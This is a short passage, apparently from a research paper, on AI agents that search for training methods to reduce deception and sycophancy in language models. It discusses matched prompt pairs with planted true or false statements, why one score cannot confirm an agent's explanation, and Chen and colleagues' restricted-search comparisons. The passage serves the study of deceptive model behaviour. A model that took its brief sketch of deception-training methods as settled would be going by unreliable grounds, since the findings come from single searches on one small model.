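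Repeating a test does not change the odds between two explanations that predict the same score, so an agent can get a right result and keep a wrong explanation for it. For example, the best method against deception used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The agent's paper argues that these pairs force the model to respond to the truth of the statement. The score shows that the whole method works, but testing this explanation would require training the model without the matched pairs.

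Chen and colleagues ran experiments of this kind for sycophancy by restricting what the agents could use and searching again. With ordinary training on example answers and free choice of data, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. When the agents could also train the model to match a version of itself, the best method closed 18.7%, compared with 26.4% without restrictions. Each condition was a single search on one small model, but the comparison suggests that the training objective mattered more than the data, which the original leaderboard could not have shown.
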